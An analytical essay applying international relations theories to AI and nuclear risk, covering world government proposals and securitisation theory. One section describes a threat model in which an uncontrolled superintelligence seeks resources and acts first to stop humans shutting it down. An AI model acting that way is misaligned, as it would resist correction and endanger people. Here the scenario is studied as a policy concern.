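Realists expect great powers to compete for a technology that could decide their relative power, and to make only agreements that require little of them. American policy in November fits this well. Three days before Trump met Xi, the Trump administration tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries' data centres. The two presidents then agreed on a principle, but nobody can check whether either country follows it.

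But the United States lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence. A government that really believed the winner of the AI race would dominate the world should not let its rival buy the means to win. A liberal who follows Moravcsik would look at what Nvidia gains from these sales. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to make its own chips, which seems closer to what a realist would expect.

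The company leaders who asked for a slowdown are harder to explain with Moravcsik's theory, which suggests that businesses would lobby for freedom to grow. They may be in a stag hunt of their own, each willing to slow down if the others do. Unlike states, American companies have a government above them that could enforce a common limit. Washington has not done so, partly because officials fear losing ground to China. Anarchy between states can therefore prolong a race between companies that the government could otherwise restrain. This supports realism more than anything in the summit declarations does.

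Constructivists can argue that American talk of a race may cause one. This claim is unusually testable here, because they would expect a Chinese crash programme to follow American threats and to become less likely when Washington shows restraint, whereas offensive realists would expect China to race as soon as its leaders believe that superintelligence is possible, whatever Americans say. The evidence so far slightly favours the constructivists, since American race rhetoric came well before any obvious Chinese race. That evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew what Chinese leaders say in private.

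Liberal institutionalists can point to a dialogue and an incident channel, and Keohane would not expect more at the beginning. Their theory faces a problem later if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, because a single successful violation could then end the repeated game that sustains cooperation. Ordinary arms control has a better chance if superintelligence arrives slowly and rivals can copy it. Nobody knows yet which will happen.

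### A rival that is not a state

A superintelligence that escaped control would fit awkwardly into all three theories. Rendall and colleagues notice that arguments about why advanced AI might seek power resemble Waltz's realism. In Waltz's theory, states must survive before they can achieve anything else. Similarly, an AI system could pursue almost any goal more effectively if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Humanity and the system could then face a security dilemma, in which people who feared the system might try to shut it down and the system might act first to prevent this.

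Realists could accept this extension, but it would undermine their advice to states, because a state that builds a superintelligence to gain power relative to China may create a stronger rival than China. If realists instead follow Mearsheimer and restrict the theory to states, it omits what might become the most powerful actor in the world. Liberals and constructivists face a milder version of this problem. They study how governments, companies and campaigners influence one another, but an uncontrolled AI might not respond to trade, reputation or shame.

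None of this shows that AI will escape control. Governments still have to choose a policy before they know whether it will, and they must look outside all three theories for an estimate of the danger. In 1946, even leaders who discounted nuclear war had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Leaders in 2026 have no comparable evidence about superintelligence, and if such evidence appears, it may come too late to act on.

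## Proposals for an authority above the state

Some realists started from fear and survival, as supporters of deterrence did, but concluded that states could not go on living with nuclear weapons under anarchy, so anarchy had to end. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) calls this view "nuclear one-worldism". Its supporters disagree about what should replace the system of sovereign states, and none has found a safe way to make the transition.

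### The state as a broken shell

John Herz, who had described the security dilemma in 1950, argued in 1957 that people give their loyalty to whatever can protect them. In medieval Europe this was often a castle or a walled town. When cannon could knock down the walls, the rulers of larger territories provided protection instead by building fortresses along their borders, which gave the state what Herz called its "hard shell". Blockades, propaganda and bombers later weakened the shell. Nuclear weapons broke it, because an enemy could now kill a country's people without first defeating its army.

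Thomas Hobbes reasoned that individuals need a common power because even a weak person can kill a strong one. Nuclear weapons undermined the old argument, which Jervis also used, that states can live without a ruler because they are harder to kill than people. Deudney later compared states before the bomb to billiard balls and states after it to eggs.

Herz partly changed his mind in 1968. Nationalism had grown stronger as colonies became independent, and the nuclear powers had found their weapons very hard to use. People had stayed loyal to states that could no longer protect them, perhaps because no larger authority offered better protection.

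### Morgenthau, Niebuhr and a conclusion without a plan

The realist theologian Reinhold Niebuhr called world government an illusion in 1949, arguing that a government cannot create the sense of community it depends on. The historian Campbell Craig writes in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that around 1960 Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau both decided that thermonuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. Morgenthau complained in 1961 that people still treated nuclear death as "only a quantitative extension of the mass destruction of the past". He had long told statesmen to follow the national interest, but a war that destroyed the nation could not serve any interest.

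Washington and Moscow would both have rejected a world state, and neither man knew how to create one despite their opposition. *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* reports Craig's view that Morgenthau wavered between describing the world and prescribing for it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed creating a world government by waging war on the Soviet Union, even though he wanted that government in order to prevent nuclear war.

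### Why Waltz's generation dropped the idea

Deudney dates the peak of support for world government from 1945 to about 1960, when the nuclear danger was smaller than it later became. Most of this period came before the superpowers had built their huge arsenals, and all of it came long before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. After that, scholars argued mainly about how many weapons deterrence required.

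Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1959 that world government was the logical remedy for war but was unattainable. In 1979 he added that the prospect of one would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". By then such a dangerous remedy also seemed unnecessary, because deterrence, the fear of retaliation, appeared to keep the peace.

This position was sensible in the 1970s, but it depends on the yearly risk staying very low for a long time. A nuclear catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 290 years at the experts' median estimate of 0.24% a year, and after about 1,400 years at the forecasters' estimate of 0.05%. Deterrence may therefore delay a catastrophe for a long time, but Waltz did not say how that time should be used.

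### Deudney's shared control

Deudney agrees that anarchy has to end, but he does not want a world state. His book *Bounding Power* (2007) takes its model from the founders of the United States, who feared both war among the separate states and a central government strong enough to oppress them. He calls his theory "republican" because it aims to restrain power both among states and above them. States would bind one another so that none could use its weapons alone, and no world ruler would control the weapons either.

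Jebari and Adler summarise Deudney's method as demobilising, separating and slowing down the means of destruction. For example, states could store warheads away from their missiles, so that preparing a launch took days, and require several independent authorities to approve it. Another option, raised in an interview with Deudney by the World Government Research Network, is to give a global agency part of the launch codes.

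Suppose a government has a 1% chance of ordering a launch by mistake during a crisis, and the agency would wrongly agree one time in ten. The risk of a mistaken launch then falls to 0.1%. The agency might also refuse to release the codes after a real attack, but deterrence could still hold. Even if the agency refused half the time, an attacker would face a 50% chance of retaliation, far above the 1% that was enough to deter in the earlier example. A harder problem is that the weapons would remain on national territory, where a government could try to bypass the codes.

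In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig thinks Russia and China would reject the plan as a Pax Americana under another name. He also doubts that an agency without its own force could reassure anyone. When the powers discussed atomic control in 1946, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating would not be enough. Craig therefore wants the great powers to compromise and create a world state that takes possession of all nuclear weapons.

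His objection applies to his own proposal too. A government that suspects a weak agency of serving the United States would be even more afraid of a strong one. Strengthening the authority to guard against cheating would therefore also increase the fear of domination. Deudney at least asks states to give up less at the start, and he thinks mutual, verified cuts in weapons are much more likely than a decision to arm a central world body.

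### Wendt's five stages

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, expects a world state to emerge whether or not anyone intends it, and guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years. He follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. A world state would not need a single army or leader, and countries could keep their own cultures and local politics. He thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

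Wendt accepts that weapons have made states vulnerable, but denies that this is enough to unite them. The threat of mutual destruction deters attack, so governments may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up sovereignty. Hobbes also explained only why people should obey a state that already exists, not how people who distrust one another could create one.

Wendt fills the gap with the philosopher Hegel's idea of the struggle for recognition. People want security, but they also want others to accept them as having rights. A master can force a slave to defer to him, but deference from someone he considers worthless means little, and the slave will resist when he can. Unequal recognition is therefore unstable. When two sides recognise each other as equals, they begin to think of themselves as a "we".

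Sovereignty is itself a form of unequal recognition, since a government can kill foreigners without answering to them. Under anarchy, groups can also fight for recognition, but arms races keep making the fighting more destructive. Wendt argues that these two pressures push the world through five stages:

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| **System of states** | Nothing; they treat one another as enemies | They exhaust each other, or the conquered rebel |
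| **Society of states** | One another's sovereignty | Limited wars become too costly, and citizens tire of dying in them |
| **World society** | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| **Collective security** | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave and rearm |
| **World state** | Rights that a common authority enforces | Wendt expects it to last |

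The last step is the hardest to believe, because great powers can protect themselves and have the most to lose. Wendt answers that small states and groups will acquire more destructive weapons, or unite into new great powers, until refusing them recognition becomes too dangerous. He mentions North Korea, but other governments have responded to its nuclear weapons mainly with sanctions and deterrence, and show no sign of offering to share sovereignty.

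### What "inevitable" means

Wendt compares the formation of a world state to a healthy puppy growing into a dog, which will happen unless the puppy dies first. In a note, he concedes that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent a world state, and he treats these as shocks from outside the system.

Increasingly destructive weapons drive the process that Wendt expects to lead to a world state, and a nuclear war arising from within that process could end it. Wendt even suggests that a regional nuclear war might help to unite people by leaving a painful memory. This could be true of a war that left most of the world standing, but nobody can guarantee that a nuclear war would stay that limited.

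Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt neglects human choice, although his theory relies on it. Shannon argues that calling a world state inevitable distracts from the conditions that might make it possible. Wendt had already answered part of this objection by writing that people still choose the path, and that believing in a world state might speed its arrival. He also warned that people could use this belief to justify war on those who refuse.

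The prediction is very hard to test, because Wendt allows any number of setbacks. He argues that if Germany and Japan had conquered the world, their victims would eventually have rebelled or won recognition, and the process would have continued. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, which looks like movement away from unification. Wendt treats this as support for his theory too, because he thinks peoples must win recognition before they can unite as equals. He may be right, but if both mergers and break-ups of states support the theory, it is not much use for predicting the next century.

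### Do all three theories lead there?

Jebari and Adler argue that realism, liberalism and constructivism all give reasons to expect a "world system of governance", meaning institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with accepted authority and make cooperation much easier. This could be a world state or a worldwide union of states resembling the European Union. They expect such a system within a few centuries and think it would substantially lower the risk of extinction.

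Their claim about risk is the stronger one. A world without great-power rivalry would have less reason to build large arsenals or rush dangerous technology, and could redirect some military spending, which totalled $2.4 trillion worldwide in 2023, to other kinds of protection. Trust would also make some defences safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a system for deflecting asteroids could increase the danger if no trusted global institution controlled it, because it could also be used to push an asteroid towards the Earth.

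The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would help so much. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its government already has roughly 4% of the incentive that a world government would have to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending rivalry between states. This is a good answer for nuclear war and arms races, but a weaker one for laboratory accidents, which could still happen under a world government.

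Jebari and Adler's forecast has less support. Among realists, they rely on the one-worlders, who mostly argued that a world authority was necessary for survival, which doesn't make it likely. Waltz and Mearsheimer expect anarchy to continue, and Mearsheimer adds that oceans prevent any state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler answer that modern fleets, satellites and cyberweapons can reach much further than the British Empire could. That makes world conquest somewhat easier to imagine but gives no reason to expect a peaceful union, and an attempt at conquest could cause the catastrophe they want to avoid.

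Supporters of an authority above the state cite the growth of institutions and trade as liberal evidence for their case. Trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. But Keohane explained how institutions work under anarchy and did not predict that anarchy would end. Wendt himself notes that liberal progress lasts only while institutions, trade and democracy do. The expiry of New START and the American withdrawal from the climate convention, both in early 2026, show how quickly governments can abandon institutions.

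Constructivism supports the forecast of a more united world only in Wendt's unusual version, and most constructivists would say that identities could widen or narrow. Wendt also takes his account of weapons from Herz and Deudney, so his argument is not independent of the realist one. Jebari and Adler have found theorists in each tradition who expect a more united world, but the traditions together do not predict one.

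### Common security without a world state

Rhys Lewis-Jones, a researcher at Cardiff University, proposes an arrangement short of world government in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (2025). He wants the great powers to replace the American-led order with "common security", the Palme Commission's idea that rivals can only be safe together. These powers would disarm, recognise one another's equal right to survive and keep their leading positions. He cites a war game about Taiwan in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties.

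He thinks states cling to nuclear weapons for "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are. NATO, for instance, calls itself a nuclear alliance. A long rivalry can be comforting even when it is physically dangerous, because it gives a government a familiar role and enemy. In his view, survival cannot be the real motive for deterrence, because deterrence puts survival at risk.

That last step does not follow, because a government may know that deterrence is dangerous and still think that disarming while a rival stays armed would be worse. Identity may explain why governments keep more weapons than they need, or why Britain and France value theirs so highly. But if the main obstacle is fear of an armed rival, a change in how governments see themselves will not remove it unless they can also verify that the rival is disarming.

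*Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?*, a shorter essay by Lewis-Jones, proposes as first steps a lasting settlement in Ukraine, new arms control talks with Russia and China, and clearer signals of defensive intent. These steps are more achievable than a world state, but the smaller countries between the great powers might suspect that the great powers were sacrificing their interests for common security.

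### Tyranny and civil war

Immanuel Kant rejected a world state because it might become a tyranny that nobody could escape. Other countries can defeat an ordinary dictatorship, shelter its refugees or help its rebels, but under a world dictatorship there would be no other countries to do these things.

Deudney replies that a world authority would also have no foreign enemies, so it would lose the usual excuse for conscription, heavy military spending and martial law. This is partly convincing, but if small groups could build nuclear or biological weapons, the authority would need to watch laboratories and factories everywhere, permanently. A ruler could also use terrorists and secessionists as an excuse just as easily as foreign enemies.

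Wendt adds that anarchy is already despotic towards outsiders, since nobody can hold a great power to account for the foreigners it kills. He also expects a world tyranny to collapse because its subjects would struggle for recognition. But he admits that very unequal states have lasted a long time, and better surveillance could help one last longer. Jebari and Adler consider only extinction in their argument, so a permanent tyranny that kept everyone alive would look like a success. Under the broader definition of an existential threat, it could itself be a catastrophe.

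Civil war is the other internal danger. If a world state owned every nuclear weapon, factions would have a strong motive to fight for control of it. Wendt would call a rebellion a crime instead of a war, but the weapons would be just as destructive. Deudney's shared control helps more, because no faction could gain the whole arsenal by seizing one capital. The Soviet Union's collapse is also some evidence that a nuclear state can break up without a war over its weapons. In 1991 its long-range nuclear weapons were in four new countries, and by the end of 1996 they were all in Russia. But this is weak evidence about a world state, because it is a single case and involved much outside help, which a world state could not get.

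### The danger of getting there

Craig compares humanity's position to riding a nuclear tiger, because keeping nuclear weapons and giving them up are both dangerous. If two powers reduced their arsenals from thousands of warheads to none, ten hidden bombs would make little difference at the start but might let their owner dominate everyone at the end. In the repeated game described earlier, this raises the chance that one betrayal wins outright, so cooperation becomes harder as disarmament nears completion. A world state with its own arsenal could deter cheating, but only if governments had already trusted it with those weapons.

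Even a successful world state could take a long time to make up for the risk of creating it. Suppose that the chance of existential catastrophe is one in six per century, as Ord estimates, and that a world state would halve it but creating one carried a single 10% chance of catastrophe. After a century, humanity's chance of having survived would be slightly lower with the world state (82.5%) than without it (83.3%). After two centuries it would be higher, at 76% against 69%. The break-even point would come after about 110 years, and the odds would be much worse if the attempt could fail and leave anarchy in place.

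Waiting for a safer, slower route is also risky. If a world system of governance took 200 years to arrive and the risk Ord estimates stayed the same until then, the chance of a catastrophe first would be 31%. Governments may have to decide how to handle superintelligence much sooner. Deudney's approach has an advantage here because states could adopt some parts of it without the rest. For example, storing warheads away from missiles would give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm, even if no world authority ever followed.

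## Why leaders put national survival before human survival

Every proposal for an authority above the state asks governments to give something up so that humanity can survive. Governments have readily conscripted citizens, censored newspapers and spent much of their income on weapons for the nation's survival, but they have done very little of this for humanity's. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain this difference by examining how leaders come to see something as a matter of survival.

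### How a danger becomes a security issue

Sears built on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, *Security*. They belong to the Copenhagen School, whose members study how people turn an issue into a matter of security. In their account it happens in steps:

1. Somebody with authority, such as a president, a general or a well-known scientist, speaks up.
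2. The speaker names a referent object, such as the nation.
3. The speaker claims that something threatens its existence and that time is short.
4. An audience, which may be the public, a parliament or a few officials, accepts or rejects the claim.
5. If the audience accepts it, the speaker can take extraordinary measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy, detention without trial or war.

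The first three steps are only an attempt at securitisation, which succeeds when the audience agrees. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares such speech to making a bet or naming a ship, because the words change something as well as describing it. Whether the threat is real is a separate question. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and the US government responded with war and detention without trial. Road accidents killed about 42,000 Americans that year but did not lead to similar measures.

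Wæver generally preferred "desecuritisation", which means taking an issue out of emergency mode and returning it to ordinary political bargaining.

### Threats larger than the state

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) argue that most securitisation happens at a "middle level", among states and similar groups, because these groups can easily present one another as threats. Someone who speaks for a single person or for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. A rival also strengthens a group's identity, and humanity as a whole has no such rival.

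They used the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation on a scale above the state. A successful macrosecuritisation can absorb smaller conflicts, as the Cold War did when governments treated local civil wars as fronts in a world struggle. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) lists the four cases that scholars usually propose: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "war on terror". The Cold War and the war on terror, which both had human enemies, dominated great powers' policies for years. The other two had no human enemy and achieved much less. This suggests that the lack of an enemy is a bigger obstacle to macrosecuritisation than the size of the referent object.

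### Sears's theory of failure

*Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Sears's doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, starts from the fact that no world body has the authority to declare an emergency for humanity, so the great powers decide together whether there is one.

Leaders of great powers face two competing accounts of a dangerous technology. In "humanity securitisation", the technology itself is the danger, and the remedy is for everyone to hold back. "National securitisation" instead treats the danger as a rival who might get the technology first, so the remedy is to stay ahead. Great powers can act together if the first account prevails among them, but their attempt fails if the second does, because they then fear one another more than they fear the common danger.

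Sears thought that three variables decide whether leaders put national or human survival first. The first is the stability of the distribution of power, since a government that sees itself losing power will worry more about a rival's next gain. The second is the power and interests of the people in each country who try to persuade the government. Scientists who want restraint may face armed services, laboratories or companies that would lose from it. The third is what leaders themselves believe about the threats.

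He applied this to three cases. The table shows roughly how the variables line up, with AI brought up to 2026.

| | Atomic energy, 1942–1946 | Biological weapons, 1968–1972 | AI since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distribution of power** | Unstable after a world war | Fairly stable | Unstable as China catches up |
| **Domestic actors** | Scientists lost influence to officials who wanted to keep the lead | Few Americans fought to keep the weapons | Companies and security officials have more influence than scientists who warn of extinction |
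| **Leaders' beliefs** | Truman half persuaded, Stalin not at all | Nixon saw little use for the weapons | Trump expects the winner to dominate |
| **Outcome** | Failure | At least partial success | Failure so far |

### How much the referent object matters

The earlier comparison between a nation's losses and humanity's can help to test the central claim. Suppose restraint would raise the chance of a rival's dominance by *r*, at a cost to the nation of *D*, and lower the chance of human extinction by *q*, which would cost the nation *L*. A leader who counts only the nation's losses will refuse restraint if

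*rD* > *qL*

If extinction is ten times as bad as dominance by the rival and *r* is 20 percentage points, the leader will accept restraint only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 2 points. If the country has 4% of the world's people and the leader counts everyone's deaths equally, extinction becomes 25 times as bad as before, and the threshold falls to 0.08 points.

The choice of referent object therefore matters a great deal if leaders think restraint would cut the risk by between 0.08 and 2 points. Outside that range it makes no difference. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will refuse restraint however much he cares about humanity, and one who thinks restraint would remove 5 points of risk will accept it for the nation's sake alone. Sears's third variable, what leaders believe, may explain much of what he attributes to the contest between the two stories.

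### How Sears counts success

A list of ten attempts to treat something as a threat to humanity underlies the three detailed cases. Four count as at least partial successes: nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone layer and nuclear winter. The other six are atomic control, global warming, the ban on nuclear weapons, AI, the "climate emergency" and the loss of biodiversity.

Some of these successes are doubtful. Sears defined failure as a response from states that was too weak to "reduce or neutralize the danger". By that standard, the biological weapons case looks like a success if it ends in 1972, when governments signed the convention. But Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme a few months earlier. If the case runs until 1992, when Russia admitted this, it would be a failure for one of the two superpowers that mattered most.

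The American side of the case also fits the theory poorly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states first gave up their biological weapons for reasons of national security and negotiated the convention afterwards. If that is right, the most successful of the three detailed cases did not require humanity securitisation to win. Including nuclear winter is also generous, because there is little evidence that it changed any government's decisions.

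### Can the theory predict anything?

Sears addressed a neglected problem. Mark Salter had complained that securitisation theory had "not provided a coherent model of failure". In the original version, an attempt could fail because the speaker made the claim badly, the issue was unsuitable, or the audience said no. The last reason hardly explains the failure. Sears improved on this list by proposing factors, such as the distribution of power and the strength of the arms lobby, that an analyst can examine before knowing how the talks will end.

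The two stories are harder to judge in advance. Historians who know that the talks of 1946 failed and the ozone talks succeeded will find plenty of speeches about the Soviet threat in the first case and about the planet in the second. If an analyst uses the same decisions to identify both the winning story and the outcome, the theory labels the failure without explaining it. A fair test would require someone to score the three variables before the outcome is known. For AI today, all three point towards failure, so the theory predicts that the American–Chinese dialogue will produce no binding limits unless one of the variables changes. This prediction can be tested, but a realist would make the same one, so its success would not favour the theory over realism.

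Three cases are also too few to show which variable matters most, or whether any of them matters. If each variable is either favourable or unfavourable, there are eight possible combinations, and these cases cover only two. All the variables were unfavourable for the bomb and AI, and all were favourable for biological weapons. Military usefulness fits the outcomes just as well, since leaders thought the bomb and AI would win wars and Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons would not. If biological weapons were counted as a failure, there would be no success left to compare with.

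Mixed cases, such as the Soviet Union in the mid-1980s, would be more informative. Soviet power was declining and the arms industry was strong, while the country's leader had unusual beliefs about security. The result was an agreement, which suggests that a leader's beliefs can outweigh both national power and the arms industry, at least in a dictatorship where he can overrule his opponents.

The dates of the four partial successes are a bigger problem. All of them came during the Cold War, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to the two treaties of 1987 on ozone and missiles. The climate talks made little headway in the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival. If rivalry were the main obstacle, we would expect the reverse. Sears could answer that he meant how stable the distribution of power is, and that the two blocs were stable for much of the Cold War. But American dominance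 in the 1990s was stable too, and the United States still rejected Kyoto. The cost of acting explains the difference between ozone and climate better than rivalry does. Sears's theory seems more useful for weapons, where holding back could give an enemy an advantage, than for pollution.

### Living as if there were no end

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a different explanation, based on ideas about time. Calling something an existential threat to humanity means saying that human history might end, but modern states, they argue, depend on the assumption that time will go on indefinitely. A campaigner who takes the threat seriously therefore ends up questioning the system of sovereign states, and officials who work within that system resist.

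In their account, officials respond by "eternalizing" the danger, or interpreting it as something humanity can live with forever. They trace this response in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992. Deterrence theory is an obvious example because it turned a weapon that might end human history into a permanent means of keeping the peace.

Unlike Sears's theory, this theory can explain why the climate talks disappointed even as the Cold War was ending. But it cannot explain why some talks do better than others, because the assumption that Uchaev and Kvartalnov blame has been in place throughout. They say that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. Governments also saved the ozone layer without questioning sovereignty.

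*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) reaches a similar result without a special idea of time. It builds on Sears but puts more weight on timing and incentives. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most of them agreed that it did, armies, alliances and budgets had grown up around it, and it had become very hard to get rid of. Social scientists call this the Collingridge dilemma.

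Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to later ones, so the risk can look acceptable to each generation until a war breaks out. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986 Howard Schuman and his colleagues found that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

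The same pattern could appear with other technologies. Governments might spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and then feel free to keep burning coal. If a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures could rise sharply. For AI, the article's online summary borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Suppose each new rung has a one-in-ten chance of exploding. A climber who thinks only about money, and treats death as losing it all, should always take one more step, because the expected result is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 times the money they have now, even though ten steps carry a 65% chance of killing everyone.

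This account is more convincing than the one about time, and it holds even if leaders do not fear foreigners. It also means that the great powers may agree too late to help.

### When China speaks for humanity

Sears's theory depends on great powers agreeing that a danger threatens everyone, but they can say so without intending to do much about it. Xi Jinping has said that "no global problem can be solved by any one country alone", and his government promotes a "community of a shared future for humankind" and a Global Security Initiative.

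Vuori studied how China has used such language since the Cold War. He describes macrosecuritisation by a state as a "power-play" for the position of a major power. A government that speaks for humanity tends to hide that it is the one speaking, which gives its own interests a moral weight they would otherwise lack. It also risks losing standing if other states ignore it. Vuori mainly concludes that China can use this language to tell a consistent story about itself, as a country with its own moral values, while its position among the major powers is changing.

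Chinese leaders may still be sincere, and American presidents who spoke for the "free world" were doing something similar. But an analyst who counted speeches about humanity would greatly overestimate how much the great powers agree. What they are willing to give up is better evidence. Vuori adds that such language can work against the state that uses it, since a danger to all humanity is a reason to limit sovereignty, which few governments defend as strongly as China's.

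Vuori's work also bears on Sears's second variable. The Copenhagen School developed its theory mainly for democracies, where governments have to persuade voters. China's leaders control the press, but Vuori notes that officials with narrow interests can still work against the leadership's policy. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow AI down would therefore have to persuade officials at home, though outsiders would see little of the argument.

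### Existential security

In 2020, three years before he finished his explanation, Sears had proposed a remedy that he called "existential security". It makes humankind the thing to be protected, and he offered it as an alternative to both national security and human security. Human security, an idea that spread in the 1990s, is about protecting individuals from harms such as hunger and violence, but it was not designed for dangers that could kill everyone.

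His article *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* gives the reasoning behind this. Herz argued that states can no longer protect their people from nuclear weapons, and the article extends that argument to every man-made existential threat.

He also wanted to redefine the great powers as states capable of destroying humanity. He measured eight leading countries against three dangers (nuclear war, climate change and AI) and found that the United States, Russia and China qualified, but Britain, France, India, Germany and Japan did not. The definition is useful because it identifies the governments with the most responsibility for preventing a catastrophe.

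But the result depends on which dangers one counts. The list omits biological weapons, which a much smaller country could probably build. The nuclear measure is uncertain too. In the climate models described earlier, famine after a war between India and Pakistan could come close to a collapse of civilisation, while even the largest war would leave survivors. The definition also leaves out private AI companies.

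### Who gets to speak for humanity?

Hobson and Corry admire Sears for making his idea of security explicit, but they doubt that "humanity" can simply replace the state in it. Empires often decided that the people they conquered were savages who did not fully count as part of humanity. The word also hides large differences between people today, because those who create the greatest dangers are seldom the most exposed to them.

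Their second objection is that if governments answer risks with emergency powers, as they do threats, the emergency will be permanent. A threat is close and direct, like an army on the border, and people accept emergency powers until it has gone. A risk is a condition that might lead to harm some day, and it never entirely goes away. As an example, Hobson and Corry cite the "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone on Earth as a protection against technologies that would let a few people cause mass destruction.

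They also suspect that the habits of national security would continue under the new name. The governments that are already strongest will probably decide what threatens humanity and what to do about it. Existential security could then serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". The invasion of Iraq in 2003 gives this fear some support. The American and British governments justified it partly by claiming that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction endangered the world, but the weapons turned out not to exist.

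Sears died before he could answer these objections, but others can answer them. Lewis-Jones argues that national security without existential security defeats its own purpose, which is survival. Refusing to treat these dangers as security matters would also leave existing emergency powers in place, including a president's power to start a nuclear war within minutes. And people who speak for humanity do not always serve the powerful. For example, the mostly small states behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons invoked humanity in opposing the nuclear powers.

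So the objection has more force against some measures than others. A treaty that obliges the strongest states to disarm or slow down does little to create a global elite, but a system that lets those states inspect, bomb or spy on everyone else might well create one. Sears's emphasis on the great powers makes this harder to avoid, because in his theory they decide what counts as an emergency.

### Should AI be a security issue?

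The same argument is now going on about AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and distinguished three ways of treating AI. A government can treat AI as a threat, with an enemy and a need for extraordinary measures. It can treat AI as a risk, which calls for precautions and safety margins. Or it can leave AI to normal politics, where safety competes with other goals.

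Most of the technical organisations treated humanity as the thing to be protected. A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in 2023, for example, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Government texts mostly focused on the nation, but in different ways. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Military themes made up 10.7% of the coded passages in its report and regulation 3.3%, compared with 1.6% and 20.3% in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since the report came from a security commission and the order was itself a set of rules.

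Critics of treating AI as a national security issue fear that doing so will protect AI companies more than the public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, they have "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Amazon, for instance, told the US government in 2025 that open markets and fast-moving technology were best for national security. This is an example of Sears's second variable, because Amazon is promoting a national security narrative from which it benefits.

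However, leaders who focus on national security can still address dangers to all of humanity. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists loss of control over AI as a national security problem, alongside terrorism and competition with China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give examples of selfish measures that would help everyone. A government afraid of terrorists could make developers limit what their systems reveal about biological weapons. A government that wanted to stop China from copying American AI could make companies guard it better, which would also keep it from criminals. The same focus on national security could equally lead to more military AI, a faster AI race, or an attack on a rival's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that a policy's effect depends less on whom it is meant to protect than on how policymakers describe the threat and what they do about it.

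Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to treat AI as a risk and gradually move it into normal politics, which would avoid emergency powers and give rivals less reason for alarm. Many useful rules don't need an emergency. Biden's order made developers report on the training and testing of their largest systems, much as drug and aircraft companies have long had to. But ordinary rules are also easy to reverse, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that a stricter system, in which governments registered and controlled every AI above a certain capability, would probably require securitisation first.

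A third group argues from national interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and *The Manhattan Trap* holds that the United States can avoid a race without abandoning its national interests. If they are right, Sears was wrong to think that the national story has to lose before great powers can act. This approach looks the most promising with the leaders now in office because it does not require them to care about humanity as a whole. They would still have to believe that the danger is large, though. A leader who puts it at a fraction of a percent could race in good conscience unless he also counted the deaths of foreigners.
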